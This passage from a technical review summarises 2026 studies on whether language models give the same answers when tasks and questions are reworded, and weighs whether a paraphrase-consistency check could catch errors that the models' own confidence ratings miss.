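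### Tests on models from 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest span of recent models, with 15 from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents, either browsing the web and handling files or dealing with airline customers. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of the instructions for each task. The latest models were generally somewhat less sensitive to rewording, but the differences between models remained large.

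They measure sensitivity by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. A model that fails ten tasks it had solved and solves ten it had failed would get a perfect score. Faghih and colleagues found that such changes cancel out in average accuracy, so this measure could also be hiding a lot of instability.

Rabanser and colleagues also ran every task five times without changing anything. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. So better models still vary a good deal on long tasks, and a check can use that variation.

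Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, examined individual answers. They wrote 350 sets of logic questions, each with an original and four rewordings. Some rewordings made only a surface change, such as putting a sentence in the passive voice, and every model was at least 94% consistent on these. Others changed the logical form, for example by asking whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

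These logical changes caused most of the errors. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the sets. The other 139 sets had at least one error, but the original answer was wrong in only about 4 of them. If a check flagged every contradiction, the original answer would be wrong in at most 3% of the flagged sets. Few users would write such double negatives, so an ordinary paraphrase check should do better. But the example shows how low a check's precision can be when a model is nearly always right on the original wording.

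Longer reasoning helped unevenly. When Gu and Chen raised the reasoning setting from none to high, the share of sets that GPT-5.4-mini got entirely right rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, while the larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved on several kinds of logic but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions, including 24 of the 50 originals and 38 of the 50 versions with a double negative. These counts mean that it gave the same wrong answer to both versions in at least 12 sets, so more reasoning had created errors that remained after at least one rewording.

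Two smaller studies of current systems found different levels of stability. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models gave matching verdicts on at least 9 of 10 pairs of reworded moral scenarios, with or without extended reasoning. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, and moral verdicts have no answer key. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of their answers, with no detectable change in accuracy.

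### Whether there are still errors to catch

A paraphrase check is worth running only if easier checks, such as asking the model for its confidence, miss some of its errors. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models gave ratings closer to their actual success rates. The ratings also generally got better at separating successes from failures on the airline tasks. On the web-browsing tasks they didn't noticeably improve, and in some of the newest models they got worse. Those models still make errors that their confidence ratings don't clearly reveal, so another check could help.

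These results don't show whether the failures would change with the wording. If a model improves mainly by correcting its uncertain answers, its remaining errors may be the ones it is most confident about, and rewording is least likely to change those.

The evidence on stability comes mostly from much older models. The newest model in the SAC3 and self-detection comparisons is GPT-4, from 2023. The Ganesh study goes up to Llama 3, from 2024, and the Faghih study up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, from 2025. Gu and Chen tested their models in April 2026, but only on logic questions with three possible answers, and Rabanser and colleagues report averages. None of these studies reports s_R and s_W for ordinary rewordings of factual questions on a model from 2026.

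Anyone who wants to rely on the check with a newer model would have to measure how often that model's right and wrong answers are stable. This gets harder as models improve, because wrong answers become rarer. At 95% accuracy, collecting 100 wrong answers takes about 2,000 questions with known answers. If 80 of those 100 were stable, the estimate of s_W, the share of wrong answers that are stable, would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.
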